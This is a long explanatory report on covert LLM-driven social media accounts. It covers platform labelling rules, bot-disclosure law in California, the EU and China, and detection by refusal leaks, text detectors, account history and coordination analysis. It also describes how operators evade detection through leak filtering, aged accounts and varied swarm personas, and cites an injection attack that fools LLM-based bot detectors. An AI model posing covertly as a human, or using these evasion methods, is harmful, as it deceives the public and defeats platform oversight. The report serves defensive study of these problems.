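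Such a profile can lose its place in Reels and Explore, where Instagram recommends accounts to people who don't follow them. Profiles that label themselves keep their normal distribution, according to Net Influencer. Hutchinson (2026), in *Instagram expands enforcement of AI content labeling*, reports that Instagram extended this policy to individual images and videos on 2 December. People who fail to label realistic AI-generated images or videos can now lose recommendations too.

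Whether this persuades an operator depends on three quantities. Let *a* be the share of an account's value that the operator loses by labelling it, *d* the share they lose if the platform catches them hiding, and *p* the probability of being caught. Hiding pays if

*p* × *d* < *a*

Suppose an AI-generated influencer earns $1,000 a month. Labelling the profile would put off some followers and cost the operator $100, while being caught without a label would lead to a demotion that costs $600. Leaving the label off then pays only if the chance of being caught is below one in six. Instagram can make labelling the better choice by detecting more unlabelled profiles or by reducing the income lost to the label.

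For the product replies, *a* is close to 1, because hardly anyone would take a labelled bot's recommendation for a customer's opinion. Even if the penalty wiped out an account's whole value, labelling would be worthwhile only if the operator was almost certain to be caught otherwise. New accounts are also cheap, so the operator loses little by trying again.

Findings on the size of *a* are mixed. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* summarises 13 experiments, with more than 3,000 participants in all, in which people who disclosed AI use were trusted less, even by those who already suspected it.

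*Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) also cites evidence that readers penalise AI writing when they believe that only some of the content comes from AI, as is the case on most social media. In the two experiments in *Labeling AI-generated media online*, labels reduced belief in a post's central claim by 0.21 and 0.25 standard deviations (a measure of how widely people's answers vary), and stated willingness to share the post by 0.15 and 0.11.

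Other results suggest that labeling AI content does its creator less harm. *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025) tested AI-written messages about public policy on 1,601 Americans. The messages were about as persuasive whether the researchers attributed them to an AI model, to a human expert or to nobody. On TikTok, Stanusch and colleagues found no relevant correlation between a video's label and its reach. Some creators may still worry that labels reduce reach, since the researchers saw a few remove their AI hashtags for a day and then restore them.

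If labelled arguments persuade as well as unlabelled ones, a political operator with one automated account might lose little by labelling it. An operator with 200 accounts would lose much more, because the accounts are supposed to look like 200 citizens who reached the same opinion independently.

### Effects on everything without a label

Labels can also change how people judge posts that don't have them. Earlier research on fact-checking, recounted in *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated*, found that when platforms mark some false stories as false, readers find the unmarked false stories more believable. Readers apparently assume that someone has checked the unmarked stories.

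AI labels seem to have a similar effect. *The Unintended Consequences of Labeling AI-Generated Media Online* reports two experiments with 11,044 participants, in which people who saw labels on some of the content rated the unlabelled content as more authentic. In *Implied Authenticity Effect?*, Pawelczyk, Dimmery and Yan (2026) used Instagram-style posts in Germany and found that labels lowered the perceived authenticity of AI-generated images by about 0.27 standard deviations and raised that of unlabelled images by about 0.05.

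The side effect is small for each image, but most AI images have no label. If both effects stayed constant, the total reduction for labelled AI images would exceed the total increase for unlabelled ones only if platforms labelled more than one AI image in six. Science Feedback's figure of 16.5% is almost exactly that share. The comparison is rough because the side effect probably depends on how many labels people see, and Science Feedback counted only misleading posts. Still, it suggests that a platform that labels few AI images could do as much harm as good.

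In a survey of 1,354 people, Höltervennhoff and colleagues found that labelling AI-generated images made participants less likely to believe false claims that came with them, as intended. But it also made participants more likely to believe false claims that came with human-made images, and more hesitant about true claims that came with labelled AI images. Participants seem to have treated the label as a judgement of whether the claim was true, when it only describes how the image was made.

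These experiments concern images, and labels on accounts may work differently. But Reddit encourages readers to draw conclusions from a missing label. Its stated aim, quoted in Biometric Update's *Reddit adds labeling for non-human accounts, weighs personhood verification methods*, is that "you know when you're talking to a person and when you're not". In the example of a million accounts, a reader who took every unlabelled account for a person would be right about 98% of them, but wrong about all 200 product accounts, which benefit most from the assumption.

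### The case for labels

Labels can be worth having even if they don't catch deceptive operators, because they protect useful bots. If a weather bot is labeled, its followers know what it is, moderators can leave it alone, and the platform is less likely to suspend it by mistake when it tightens detection. Registration also gives Reddit a way to contact the developer when a bot malfunctions.

A labelling rule also makes enforcement simpler, as X's ban on browser automation does. A platform can remove the 200 product accounts for being automated and unlabelled, before they deceive anybody and without having to judge whether a polite recommendation for a running shoe is harmful.

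The labelling rule also lets a platform ask more of unlabelled accounts. Once honest operators can easily declare their bots, there are fewer innocent reasons for an unlabelled account to behave like a program. Reddit may then ask the account to confirm that a person is present. Without labels, Reddit would make the same demand of helpful bots, such as AutoModerator and those that convert miles to kilometres.

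As with that ban, however, the platform has to recognise the automation first. TechSpot reports that Instagram must either detect an AI persona or rely on its creator's honesty, and that Instagram admits people can remove the technical markers it looks for.

Detection also produces mistakes. Instagram acknowledges that its systems "may not always get this right", according to Hutchinson, and lets creators request a review. Net Influencer explains that a profile that has lost recommendations can recover them by adding the label or by appealing. A real woman whose heavily edited photographs look artificial might get her audience back faster by adding the label. If many real people did the same, the label would no longer reliably show that a persona was invented.

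### What would make an agent's identity binding

Some proposals would go beyond labels and give each AI agent an identifier, like a vehicle's number plate. The identifier might record which system the agent runs on, who is responsible for it and what that person has authorised it to do. A signature would protect the record from alteration. X could then distinguish the woman's congratulatory message from a spam network's replies, even though a program sent both.

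An identifier does not bind operators who can leave it off, so platforms would have to refuse or restrict automated actions without one. This is easy on an API, because every request already needs credentials, and X's Chat API bots come close to having such an identifier. On the website, requests without an identifier come from ordinary people as well as hidden bots. Refusing them all would lock out nearly everyone, so a platform would have to detect the bots in some other way or ask people to prove they are human.

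Issuers would also have to check who each operator is and be able to revoke identifiers. Revocation would hardly matter if a banned operator could get a new identifier for ten cents, as with a phone check. A platform would need to know which issuers do these checks properly and stop accepting identifiers from those that don't. Stricter checks would make the system harder to abuse but would also burden hobbyists and anyone with a good reason to run a bot anonymously, such as a critic of an authoritarian government.

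Model suppliers could attach identifiers to the agents they host, but nobody can ensure that an open-weight model running on an operator's own computer carries one. If the law required disclosure, operators who failed to disclose could be fined as well as lose their accounts, but the authorities would still have to find those operators.

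## Can the law make operators disclose?

A platform can suspend an account that breaks its labelling rule, but only the state can fine the operator. California, the European Union and China all have rules that might apply to the 200 product accounts, though only California's law is specifically about bots that pose as people.

| | California | European Union | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applies since | July 2019 | 2 August 2026 | September 2025 |
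| Who must disclose | Anyone who uses a bot deceptively to sell something or influence a vote | Providers of AI systems that converse or generate content; deployers who publish deepfakes or public-interest text | AI services, and users who publish AI-generated content |
| To whom | People the bot communicates with | People who meet the system or its output; software, through hidden marks | Readers, through visible labels; platforms, through metadata |
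| Main exemptions | Bots without such a purpose | Obvious AI; personal use by deployers; text under human review and editorial responsibility; scientific research | An AI service may omit the visible label at a user's request |
| Platform's duty | None | None under these rules, unless it provides or uses the AI itself | Check for metadata and label the content |
| Penalty | None in the statute; up to $2,500 per violation under another law | Up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover | Set by other laws |

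### California's test of intent

California's *Senate Bill No. 1001* (2018) defines a bot as an automated account whose actions or posts are all or nearly all "not the result of a person". This includes LLM-driven accounts as well as simple scripts. An operator who misleads people in California about a bot's artificial identity breaks the law only if the operator also aims to deceive them about the content of a message in order to promote a sale or influence an election. Operators who clearly and conspicuously disclose the bot are not liable.

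A prosecutor therefore has to prove a good deal about the operator's intent. This statute allows a bot that poses as a lonely widower and only chats. It also allows a bot that spreads rumours about a foreign war, unless its operator wants to influence a vote.

If a shoe company in San Diego ran the 200 accounts, it would probably be liable, because the replies pose as customers' opinions, falsely describe wearing the shoes and try to sell them. But the statute does not specify who may enforce it or what a court may award, as Swartz (2019) complained. The law firm Perkins Coie's *I Am Robot* (2019) concludes that private individuals cannot sue under it, while the state's Attorney General can seek up to $2,500 per violation under the Unfair Competition Law. If a court counted each reply as a violation, one day's 2,000 replies could cost the company $5 million.

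The wording also covers an anonymous company abroad that sends the same replies to Californians. To fine the company, though, the Attorney General would have to identify it and then collect the money in another country. The law doesn't require X to look for such accounts. The original bill would have required platforms to take users' reports of hidden bots, respond quickly and report regularly to the Attorney General, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1001* (2018), but the legislature dropped these requirements.

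A second bill, in 2025, would have removed the test of intent. The version described in the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 410* (2025) covered any autonomous bot that a reasonable person could mistake for a human. The bot would have had to disclose what it was at first contact and answer truthfully when asked, and public prosecutors could have sought $1,000 per violation. The Assembly passed the bill 77 to 2, but a Senate committee held it on 29 August 2025, according to LegiScan's *CA AB410* (2025). The 2018 prohibition therefore still stands.

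### The EU's providers and deployers

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act gives different duties to providers and deployers of AI systems. A provider develops an AI system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. A deployer uses an AI system under its own authority, except in a personal, non-professional activity. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) interpret these roles, but only the EU's Court of Justice can give a binding interpretation.

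In December 2026 the duties that matter for social media accounts all apply:

- Providers must design systems that interact directly with people so that those people know they are dealing with AI. The guidelines expressly include AI bots on social networks, and require AI agents to disclose on whose behalf they act.
- Providers must mark synthetic text, images, audio and video in a form that software can detect. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, gave systems already on the market before 2 August until 2 December to comply, according to the law firm Faegre Drinker (2026). That extension has now expired.
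- Deployers must label deepfakes (realistic synthetic images, audio or video that could pass as authentic) and AI-generated text that informs the public on matters of public interest. The text needs no label if a person has reviewed its substance and somebody takes editorial responsibility for it.

Suppose a shoe company in Lyon builds the software for the 200 accounts. As the provider, it would have to make each account announce that it is an AI and name the company. The company might object that it hid its name and so never put the software into service "under its own name", but a court may well reject that argument because accepting it would reward concealment.

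If the company buys a finished tool instead, the seller is the provider and must build in the disclosure. The company is then a deployer, with no general duty to announce a bot. It would not normally have to label text either, because the European Commission excludes advertising copy unless it makes claims about matters such as health. Praise for a shoe's cushioning would need no label, but a claim that the shoe cures knee pain might. AI-generated portraits on the profiles might also need labels, because the guidelines treat a realistic synthetic influencer who tests a sponsored product as a deepfake. A brand that hires an advertising agency without deciding whether or how the agency uses AI is not a deployer. Separate EU consumer law still prohibits misleading claims about products.

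The rules are stricter for political accounts because an opinion about an election is a matter of public interest. An operator could avoid the text label by having an editor check the facts of each post, but a quick grammar check would not be enough.

GovAI's *Labeling of AI Agent Activity in Article 50 of the EU AI Act*, written before the final guidelines, warned that people could mistake synthetic likes and shares for human opinion and that it was unclear whether Article 50 covered them. The final guidelines count actions as well as words as interaction, but they also require an exchange of a "conversational or responsive character", so Article 50 may not cover an account that only likes posts.

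Ordinary users have few obligations under these rules. The woman whose agent congratulates a friend has no duty as a deployer because her use is personal, but the company that supplies the agent must design it to disclose that it is an AI. There is also an exemption for scientific research. The example in the guidelines is an experiment on whether people can tell a speaking AI system from a human. The Zurich team might have qualified for that exemption if its system had been developed specifically for research, regardless of what the forum's moderators thought of the ethics.

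Article 50 also applies to foreign operators who direct their output at people in the EU. An anonymous operator could ignore it as easily as California's law, but it is easier to enforce against a commercial model supplier. OpenAI, for instance, must now mark the text its models generate, whether or not the operator wants a mark. X could look for that mark in the 2,000 replies, but short replies give only weak statistical evidence. The guidelines also only encourage platforms to preserve marks and help people detect AI content, and do not require it. An operator can also avoid the supplier by using an open-weight model. Article 50 places the marking duty on whoever builds the complete AI system, not on a company that publishes only a model, so the duty would then fall on the operator who wants to hide.

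### China's checks by platforms

China's measures apply to individual pieces of content, regardless of who or what runs the account. AI services must put visible labels on their output and embed metadata that includes the provider's name and a content number, according to *China released new measures for labelling AI-generated and synthetic content* (2025), on the law firm blog Technology's Legal Edge. A user may ask for a copy without the visible label. Anyone who publishes AI-generated content must declare it and use the platform's labelling function, according to Loeb & Loeb's *China's AI Labeling Measures and Mandatory National Standards Take Effect September 1* (2025). App stores must check the labelling arrangements of apps that offer generative AI.

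The main difference from California and the EU is that China requires platforms to check for the metadata and add a visible label if they find any. Inside Privacy's *China Releases New Labeling Requirements for AI-Generated Content* describes two weaker labels for content without metadata: "possible" if a user reports that AI generated it, and "suspected" if the platform has other evidence. In each case, the platform also adds its own metadata.

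If a company in Shanghai ran the 200 accounts on a Chinese platform, it would break the rules by not declaring that the replies were AI-generated. But the replies would arrive as plain text, so the metadata check would find nothing, and the platform would have to notice some other sign of AI. OCPL's *Labelling AI-Generated Content in China* includes such detection among the platform's duties. However, Geopolitechs' *CAC Tech Bureau Head on China’s AI-Generated Content Labeling Rules* quotes an official of the country's internet regulator as explaining that detection is not mandatory, which keeps costs manageable. Both sources can be right if a platform must label content it suspects is AI-generated but need not run a detector to find it.

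If an operator on the same platform were anonymous and foreign, that would matter less here than in California, because the platform can label a reply "suspected" without knowing who sent it, and the authorities know where to find the platform. However, readers could not tell from 2,000 labels on individual replies that one operator controlled all 200 accounts, and accounts that only like posts publish nothing to label.

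The measures set no fines themselves. Loeb & Loeb explains that internet, telecommunications, police and broadcasting authorities deal with violations under existing laws.

### Newer American laws

The Future of Privacy Forum's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026) counts nearly 100 chatbot bills in American states in 2026. Legislators have focused mostly on products that people knowingly open and talk to. Tobey, Carr and Atleson (2026), in *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers*, compare twelve state laws on "companion" chatbots, three already in effect and nine due to take effect in 2027. These laws apply to systems that hold continuing conversations, so they are unlikely to cover an account that leaves one remark about running shoes under a stranger's post.

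Some of California's newer laws come closer to requiring disclosure. From 1 January 2027, any company with yearly revenue above $500 million will have to disclose its AI chatbots to the customers who deal with them, according to Focal News' *California's 2027 Law Blitz* (2026). A very large shoe company might have to label its 200 accounts under this law, if the strangers they answer count as customers. A small marketing agency would be below the revenue threshold.

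Another California law lets the state fine creators $5,000 for paid political posts without a disclosure (Stan, 2026, *California will fine paid political posts $5,000*). It could apply to people who take money to post a campaign's AI-written messages, but it covers the payment, not the automation. Since August 2026, California has also required large providers to put hidden marks in AI-generated images, video and audio. The advertising company Billo (2026) does not list text among the material that needs a mark, so the product replies would not carry one.

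### Enforcement so far

A web search found no lawsuit, fine or settlement under California's bot law, which is more than seven years old. The search could have missed cases that appear only in court files, and it did not cover enforcement in the EU or China. Enforcement in California may increase. *California Continues to Lead on AI with New Legislation and Enforcement Steps* (Cease, Weaver and colleagues, 2025) reports that Attorney General Rob Bonta plans to hire an AI expert and "investigative technologists" to help enforce the state's recent AI laws.

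The European Commission (2026) says that it and national authorities in the EU gained their enforcement powers only on 2 August 2026, so there has been little time to complete an investigation.

China's regulator has been more visibly active. The official cited by Geopolitechs said that major platforms had complied quickly and that labelling had expanded rapidly. Tech Jacks Solutions, a compliance advice website, describes a campaign in February 2026 that penalised accounts for violating the labelling rules. Those violations could include posting synthetic videos without a label, so the campaign is not evidence that the authorities can find covert LLM-driven accounts.

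### If offenders ignore the law

A spammer who ignores X's rules will probably ignore a statute too. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection conceded that bad actors were unlikely to disclose their bots, but argued that disclosure by everyone else would teach people how common bots are and make them more vigilant. The labelling experiments cast doubt on this argument, because labels on some images made the unlabelled ones seem more authentic.

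A better argument for the law is that many operators are ordinary businesses with more to lose than their social media accounts. The operations that Anthropic exposed included a French advertising agency and an Istanbul technology company. A suspension costs an operator at most the value of the account, but a fine can exceed everything the operator earns. At one cent per reply, 2,000 replies a day bring in $7,300 a year, and three violations at California's maximum would cost $7,500. At ten cents per reply, it would take 30 violations to exceed the year's income, but accounts posting over a 16-hour day would produce that many replies in less than an hour. Even a small chance of prosecution could deter such a business.

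The size of the fine hardly matters to an operator whom no prosecutor can identify or reach. This includes a network backed by Russian military intelligence and, in practice, a careful spammer in a country that does not cooperate.

The law can still hinder such operators by regulating the companies they depend on. Under the EU's rules, a firm that sells software for running social media bots must build disclosure into it. This should mostly affect customers who cannot write their own software, since Radivojevic and colleagues found that simple coding skills were enough to automate an account.

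Lawsuits can also produce evidence that a platform lacks. X never sees the operator's prompts, but a court can order a company within its jurisdiction to hand over records, and a prompt for 200 imaginary customers would be strong evidence of intent. Prosecutors don't always need a bot law to bring such a case. California already prohibits false advertising, and an invented customer's recommendation may be false whether a person or a model wrote it. The bot law adds more in elections, where there may be no comparable ban on misleading advertising that covers a fake voter's opinion.

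### Free speech and anonymity

The First Amendment to the US Constitution limits the government's power to compel speech as well as to forbid it. This may protect bots' output, since people write the code and often the words, so a bot's speech may be its author's. EFF, a digital-rights organisation, accepted the narrower 2018 law after helping to amend it, but objected to AB 410. According to the Assembly committee's summary of its letter, EFF argued that requiring every bot to disclose, whether deceptive or not, served no significant public interest and was unconstitutional.

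The committee found this more convincing for scripted bots, which can deliver only the messages their programmers wrote, than for language models, which produce sentences nobody chose in advance. It cited a 2024 Supreme Court opinion in which Justice Amy Coney Barrett suggested that constitutional protection might weaken as an AI's output becomes less connected to a person's choices. It also noted that courts review disclosure rules less strictly than bans and routinely uphold them.

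That reasoning is weaker when an operator controls the message closely. Someone who spends hours instructing a model to express her own views on housing may be using it much as other campaigners use a ghostwriter. The committee accepted that it would be hard to judge how much a person had contributed in such cases, and its amendments exempted bots under human oversight. This protects more speech, but it also gives deceptive operators a reason to hire someone to approve drafts.

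Oakland Privacy, a campaign group that opposed AB 410, was more concerned about anonymity. It argued that people use aliases to avoid harassment or losing their jobs, and that whistleblowers may start using bots for the same reason. A label that reads only "bot" need not reveal anyone's name, but the EU's requirement that agents disclose whom they act for could put a dissident at risk if it applied to her bot. An exemption for anonymous political speech would protect her, but someone running 200 fake accounts that pose as voters would claim it too.

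Duties on platforms can threaten the anonymity of people who use no automation. EFF said the reporting system in California's original 2018 bill would have become a censorship tool and led platforms to take down lawful human speech. For example, political opponents could have reported a real person as a bot, and a platform under pressure to respond quickly might have suspended her or asked her to prove who she was.

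## What can posts, account history and coordination reveal?

Labels and fines don't expose the 200 product accounts while nobody knows who runs them. But the accounts have to act in public, so their replies, profiles and similarities to one another are evidence.

### The bots that posted their own refusals

In 2023 the easiest way to find LLM-driven accounts was to search for refusals they had posted by mistake. ChatGPT often used the phrase "as an ai language model" when it refused a request, and an operator whose software posted every answer unread would sometimes post a refusal too. Yang and Menczer (2023), in *Anatomy of an AI-powered malicious social botnet*, searched almost seven months of Twitter posts for the phrase and found 12,226 tweets from 9,112 accounts.

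Yang and Menczer checked 100 of these accounts by hand and judged that 76 probably belonged to people who were posting or sharing ChatGPT's answers. But some of the suspicious accounts kept linking to the same three websites, which posed as news outlets, shared an IP address and prompted visitors to install dubious software. The researchers found 1,140 accounts in their results that linked to at least one of these sites, and named the group the fox8 botnet after one of them.

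The fox8 accounts mainly promoted cryptocurrency. They posted selfies stolen from other websites and had a fairly balanced mix of original posts, replies and reposts. On average they had only 74 followers, but most were more than seven years old. With the middle of its scale as the threshold, Botometer, the bot-scoring tool that Hickey and colleagues later used on X, classified nearly all of them as human.

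The phrase worked as a clue only because the operator was careless. A simple keyword filter would have caught the refusals before they were posted, and a model that never refuses wouldn't have produced any. Every account in the fox8 collection had posted the phrase at least once, so the collection misses accounts in the same network that never did, and nobody knows how many there were. The posts containing the phrase are also unrepresentative of the network's output. About 81% were refusals to write harmful or hateful content, but harmless requests rarely lead to a refusal, so most of the network's ordinary posts didn't contain the phrase.

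The notes left in CopyCop's articles show that operators were still making this kind of mistake later. Platforms should search for such leaks, since searching takes little effort and the results rarely need much interpretation once someone has ruled out people quoting a chatbot. But fewer leaks could mean either that there are fewer LLM-driven accounts or that their operators have learned to filter the leaks out.

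### One post and twenty posts

Even if an account never reveals that a language model runs it, a platform can still examine the writing in its posts. Some AI-text detectors measure how predictable the wording is to a language model, because models tend to choose likely words. Others are trained on examples of human and machine writing. Both kinds score each text, and someone has to decide how high a score is suspicious.

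Yang and Menczer tried this with a detector that OpenAI offered but later withdrew. They averaged the scores of each account's posts and chose the threshold that best separated the 1,140 fox8 accounts from 1,140 human ones, which gave a fairly good F1 score of 0.84. They then applied the same threshold to 1,986 accounts from a random sample of Twitter, and it labelled 815 of them (41%) as bots. They inspected the 250 accounts with the highest scores, and only a few looked suspicious. Many of the others had posted just one or two very short tweets. The words "thank you" and "amen" each scored over 60 out of 100, above the threshold of 52.7.

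Trokhymovych, Baeza-Yates and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Creation and Detection of AI-Generated Social Bot Content*, suspected that detectors learn from unrealistic examples, such as human posts that a model has merely rephrased. They made a harder set by having models impersonate real people on Reddit and Telegram. One model described each person using up to ten of their past conversations. In one version, the program also retrieved the five past discussions most similar to the current one. A second model then wrote a reply to replace the person's real one, at about the same length. The team replaced long dashes and curly quotation marks unless that person used them. This produced 263,594 pairs of real and imitated messages in 17 languages.

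The team trained its own detectors on these pairs and tested them on people who were not in the training data. The best reached an AUC of 0.969 on single messages, while existing detectors scored between 0.60 and 0.70. On single posts from the fox8 collection, which none of the detectors had seen, the team's three best detectors scored only 0.71 to 0.72. Part of that drop may come from the labels, because Yang and Menczer could not guarantee that ChatGPT had written everything the fox8 accounts posted. If a detector correctly classified a bot account's post as human-written, that answer might have been counted as wrong.

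Short posts are hard to judge because they contain few choices of wording, and people make many of the same ones. The team's best detector overall scored 0.920 on messages of up to 50 characters and 0.990 on messages of more than 150. The existing detectors scored between 0.58 and 0.63 on the short messages, not much better than guessing.

However, a platform can judge an account by many posts rather than one. When Trokhymovych and colleagues averaged the scores of all of an account's posts, the best AUC on fox8 rose to 0.989. With only 20 posts per account, it was about 0.97.

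Some arithmetic shows why averaging helps so much. If the scores of bot posts and human posts each follow a bell curve with the same spread, an AUC of 0.72 means that the two averages lie about 0.82 standard deviations apart. Averaging *n* independent posts leaves this gap unchanged but divides the random variation by √*n*, so that

gap after *n* posts = 0.82 × √*n* standard deviations

After 20 posts the gap is about 3.7 standard deviations, which corresponds to an AUC above 0.99. The measured figure is a little lower, presumably because one person's posts are not independent. Someone who naturally writes like a chatbot will consistently get high scores, and averaging more of their posts won't correct the error.

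The 200 product accounts would each provide 20 replies in two days. The accounts in the Zurich experiment, which posted about once a day, would have taken almost three weeks to provide that many. An account that only likes posts would never provide any. The woman who has a chatbot correct her grammar could get a high average too.

The fox8 result is probably also too optimistic for 2026. Trokhymovych and colleagues point out that the botnet predates today's better models and that its accounts had revealed themselves. In their test, messages were harder to detect when they came from the larger of two models or from models that had seen the person's similar past discussions. All their detectors did worse in Chinese, where the detector that was best overall scored 0.733. They advise against using the detectors to ban accounts automatically and want a person to review any punishment.

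### What an account's history adds

Account-history features, such as an account's age, followers and past activity, build up slowly. An operator can have a model rewrite a reply in a second but cannot change the account's registration date. Katyal (2026), in *Account-history features for social bot detection*, tested how well these features identify bots without using the text of posts.

The data covered 2,432 Twitter accounts, including 1,045 bots. Katyal calculated 24 history features for each account, including posts per day since registration, the ratio of accounts followed to followers, whether the profile still had its default design, and the number of digits in the username. Usernames and designs don't build up over time, but the model that writes the posts doesn't affect them. For comparison, Katyal used 12 content features, which measured the length of the user's biography and one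 sample post and counted the links, hashtags and similar marks in them.

Katyal then trained random forests, which combine the votes of several hundred decision trees. The history features alone reached an AUC of 0.977, the content features 0.830, and both together 0.981. In a test on 730 accounts at the standard threshold, the history detector missed 11.8% of the bots and wrongly flagged 3.4% of the humans, while the content detector missed 32.2% and wrongly flagged 13.0%.

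To simulate an operator with a language model, Katyal gave the bots' posts about as many links, hashtags and mentions as human posts, and reduced the number of words in capitals and repeated exclamation marks. The content detector's AUC fell from 0.842 to 0.785, while the history detector's stayed at 0.981. (The starting figure for the content detector differs from 0.830 because this test used a single split of the data.) In a harsher test, Katyal replaced the bots' content features with values drawn from human accounts, and the content detector's AUC fell to 0.466, slightly worse than guessing.

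These results support the common-sense view that account history is harder to fake than text, but they don't show that checking history would expose LLM-driven accounts. The test used fixed rules, not a language model, to make all the changes. The history detector's performance could not have changed, because none of its features depended on the text. The content detector was also weak, since it only counted surface features in a biography and one post, whereas the detectors of Trokhymovych and colleagues analysed the wording of many posts.

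The choice of accounts is a bigger problem. The data dates from 2017 and 2018, and 46% of the humans had a verified badge, compared with 1% of the bots. At the time, Twitter gave badges mainly to well-known people and organisations. Removing the badge and other profile features from the detector lowered its AUC by only 0.001, but well-known people also differ from bots in other ways. Going by the average of the logarithms, the typical human had nearly 10,000 followers and the typical bot about 175. Most real users have far fewer than 10,000, so a detector that is good at telling celebrities from bots may be much worse with somebody who joined last month and follows a few friends.

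People had also assigned the labels by looking at the profiles. If they took a new account with few followers and no picture for a bot, the detector may have learned to reproduce their judgement, including its mistakes. Katyal also ran the detector on 100 accounts from a newer collection, and it gave 16 of them a better than even chance of being bots. Those accounts had no labels, so nobody could check the results.

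Katyal concedes that account history doesn't expose an operator who patiently builds up accounts, buys old ones or steals them. In Katyal's data, bot accounts were about four years old on average and human accounts nearly seven. Most accounts in the fox8 botnet, for example, were more than seven years old, so they would have looked human by age. Their 74 followers might have suggested they were bots, but many real people have no more than that.

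Even an old account's posts may show when it changed hands. Katyal gives the example of an account that spends six years on a quiet hobby and then six weeks on coordinated political messages. Similarly, a gardening account that has been silent for two years and suddenly recommends running shoes ten times a day would deserve a closer look. The study did not test this idea, and a real owner's interests can also change. An operator who wants to avoid such a sudden change has to pay for each account and then keep it posting about its old topics for a while, which delays the advertising.

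### A detector that combines the evidence

Since text and history fail in different circumstances, it makes sense to use both. TRACE-Bot, the detector that Wang and colleagues built for LLM-driven accounts, does this in four steps:

1. The program collects the profile, including the name, biography, registration date, follower counts and settings.
2. It turns the account's activity into a string of letters, with O for an original post, R for a repost and P for a reply, and compresses the string as a computer compresses a file. A repetitive string such as OPOPOPOP shrinks more than an irregular one, so the amount of shrinkage measures how mechanical the routine is.
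3. Two detectors of AI text score every post. The program records the average, the spread, the extremes and the share of posts with unusually high scores.
4. The language model GPT-2 converts the text of the profile into a list of numbers, and a small neural network processes the numerical evidence. A final network combines the two results and labels the account as human or bot.

Wang and colleagues tested TRACE-Bot on the fox8 collection, with its 1,140 matching human accounts, and on BotSim-24, which contains 1,906 bots from a simulated social network and 1,000 genuine users. They also removed parts of the evidence to see how much each contributed. The table gives the share of correct verdicts.

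| Evidence used | fox8 | BotSim-24 |
|---|---|---|
| Profile, activity and posts | 98.46% | 97.50% |
| Profile only | 98.46% | 99.00% |
| Activity only | 88.16% | 55.00% |
| Posts only | 82.24% | 79.50% |

With only the profile, the detector did as well on fox8 as it did with all three kinds of evidence, and it did better on BotSim-24. These results suggest that the activity and the posts added nothing once the detector had the profile, although Wang and colleagues conclude that the three kinds of evidence complement each other.

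The reason may be where the "LLM bot" labels came from. All the fox8 bots link to the same three websites and probably belong to one operator, and their biographies commonly mention cryptocurrency. The human accounts come from four collections assembled for other purposes years before ChatGPT. A detector could therefore score well by recognising cryptocurrency profiles from 2023. One account that Wang and colleagues discuss as a success is called "BTC Hope" and has a biography full of cryptocurrency terms. They divided the accounts at random, so bots from the same network appeared in both the training and the test data. The test therefore measured how well TRACE-Bot finds further members of a botnet it was trained on, where it made only seven mistakes in 456 accounts (98.46% accuracy).

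A platform that has found 50 of the product accounts could train a detector on them and look for the other 150. But it needs the first 50, and the result gives little idea of how well TRACE-Bot would do against another operator who sells shoes. BotSim-24 doesn't settle this, because a simulation determined how its bots behave. A better test would train the detector on one operator's accounts and try it on another's. Trokhymovych and colleagues came closer to this by testing their detectors on fox8, which was not in the training data.

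Some newer detectors are language models that read an account's profile and posts and classify it as bot or human, but text in those posts can mislead them. *Breaking and Defending LLM-Powered Social Media Bot Detection Systems* (Orenstein and Birman, 2026) found that such attacks reduced accuracy from 90% to 73%. A defence that used several models to check for manipulation raised accuracy to 86%, but the system still wrongly flagged 13% of human accounts, about the same share as before the attack.

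### How to find a group

The fox8 accounts looked like people individually, but Yang and Menczer found an unusual pattern in the connections between them. On average, each account followed about 13 others in the botnet, and about as many followed it back, with little variation between accounts. In ordinary networks, a few accounts have many followers and most have few. Such an even distribution suggests that a program assigned the connections.

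To detect coordination, an analyst chooses a behaviour to compare across accounts, such as which links they share, which posts they repost, what wording they use or when they are active. The analyst lists what each account did and usually gives rare items more weight, because two accounts are less likely to share the same obscure link by coincidence than the day's biggest news story. A program then calculates how similar each pair of accounts is and connects the pairs that are more similar than chance would explain. Uncoordinated accounts should have few connections, so a dense cluster is suspicious.

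Unrelated accounts share links by chance more often than one might expect. Suppose a million accounts choose independently from 10,000 links, and each link appears on 100 accounts. Each link then creates 4,950 pairs of accounts, and all the links together create about 50 million. Connecting every such pair would be useless for identifying coordination. But if the analyst requires three links in common, chance should produce only about 0.08 pairs. A group of 200 accounts that all share the same three links would stand out because it would create 19,900 pairs.

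People don't choose independently, so the real threshold has to be higher. Football fans, for example, share the same links because they read the same news. To allow for this, Yang and Menczer compared fox8 with the 7,972 other accounts that had posted the chatbot phrase, many of whose owners presumably shared an interest in AI. The chance that one account had replied to another was 0.2% within fox8, about 12 times the 0.016% within the comparison group.

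Major events make innocent accounts look coordinated too. For *TeleTwin* (2026), Antonakaki and Ioannidis collected more than a million messages from 195 public Telegram channels that covered the conflicts between Israel and Gaza and between Israel and Iran. On 13 June 2025, when war with Iran began, the channels published 10,201 messages about the conflicts, ten times as many as on a typical day that summer. One forward in ten followed the original within about two minutes. A detector that treated every sudden burst or quick repost as coordination would have flagged much of the ordinary news traffic, just as the timing measure of Hickey and colleagues flagged the National Basketball Association. *Optimal and heuristic strategies for evaluating the influence of coordinated behavior* (2026) treats the distinction between intentional coordination and spontaneous collective behaviour as essential.

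### Personas that vary their wording and rhythm

An operator can also try to make coordinated accounts look independent. *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, Science, 2026) argues that LLMs make this much easier. Each persona in a swarm of cooperating AI agents can have its own tone, slang and posting rhythm, so detectors that look for copied text or simultaneous activity may find nothing. The article is partly a forecast, and it separates documented trends from projections.

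Schroeder and colleagues nevertheless make platform-wide detection of improbable coordination their first line of defence. They want platforms to run it continuously on live traffic and submit it to public audits. This approach lets a platform check whether accounts are independent without deciding whether their posts are true. The aim is to make manipulation more expensive and easier to discover, since they don't expect any detector to prevent it completely. An earlier version of the article, *How Malicious AI Swarms Can Threaten Democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2025), also suggests looking for groups of accounts whose opinions shift together. For example, two hundred personas might word their posts differently but all turn against the same politician on the same day.

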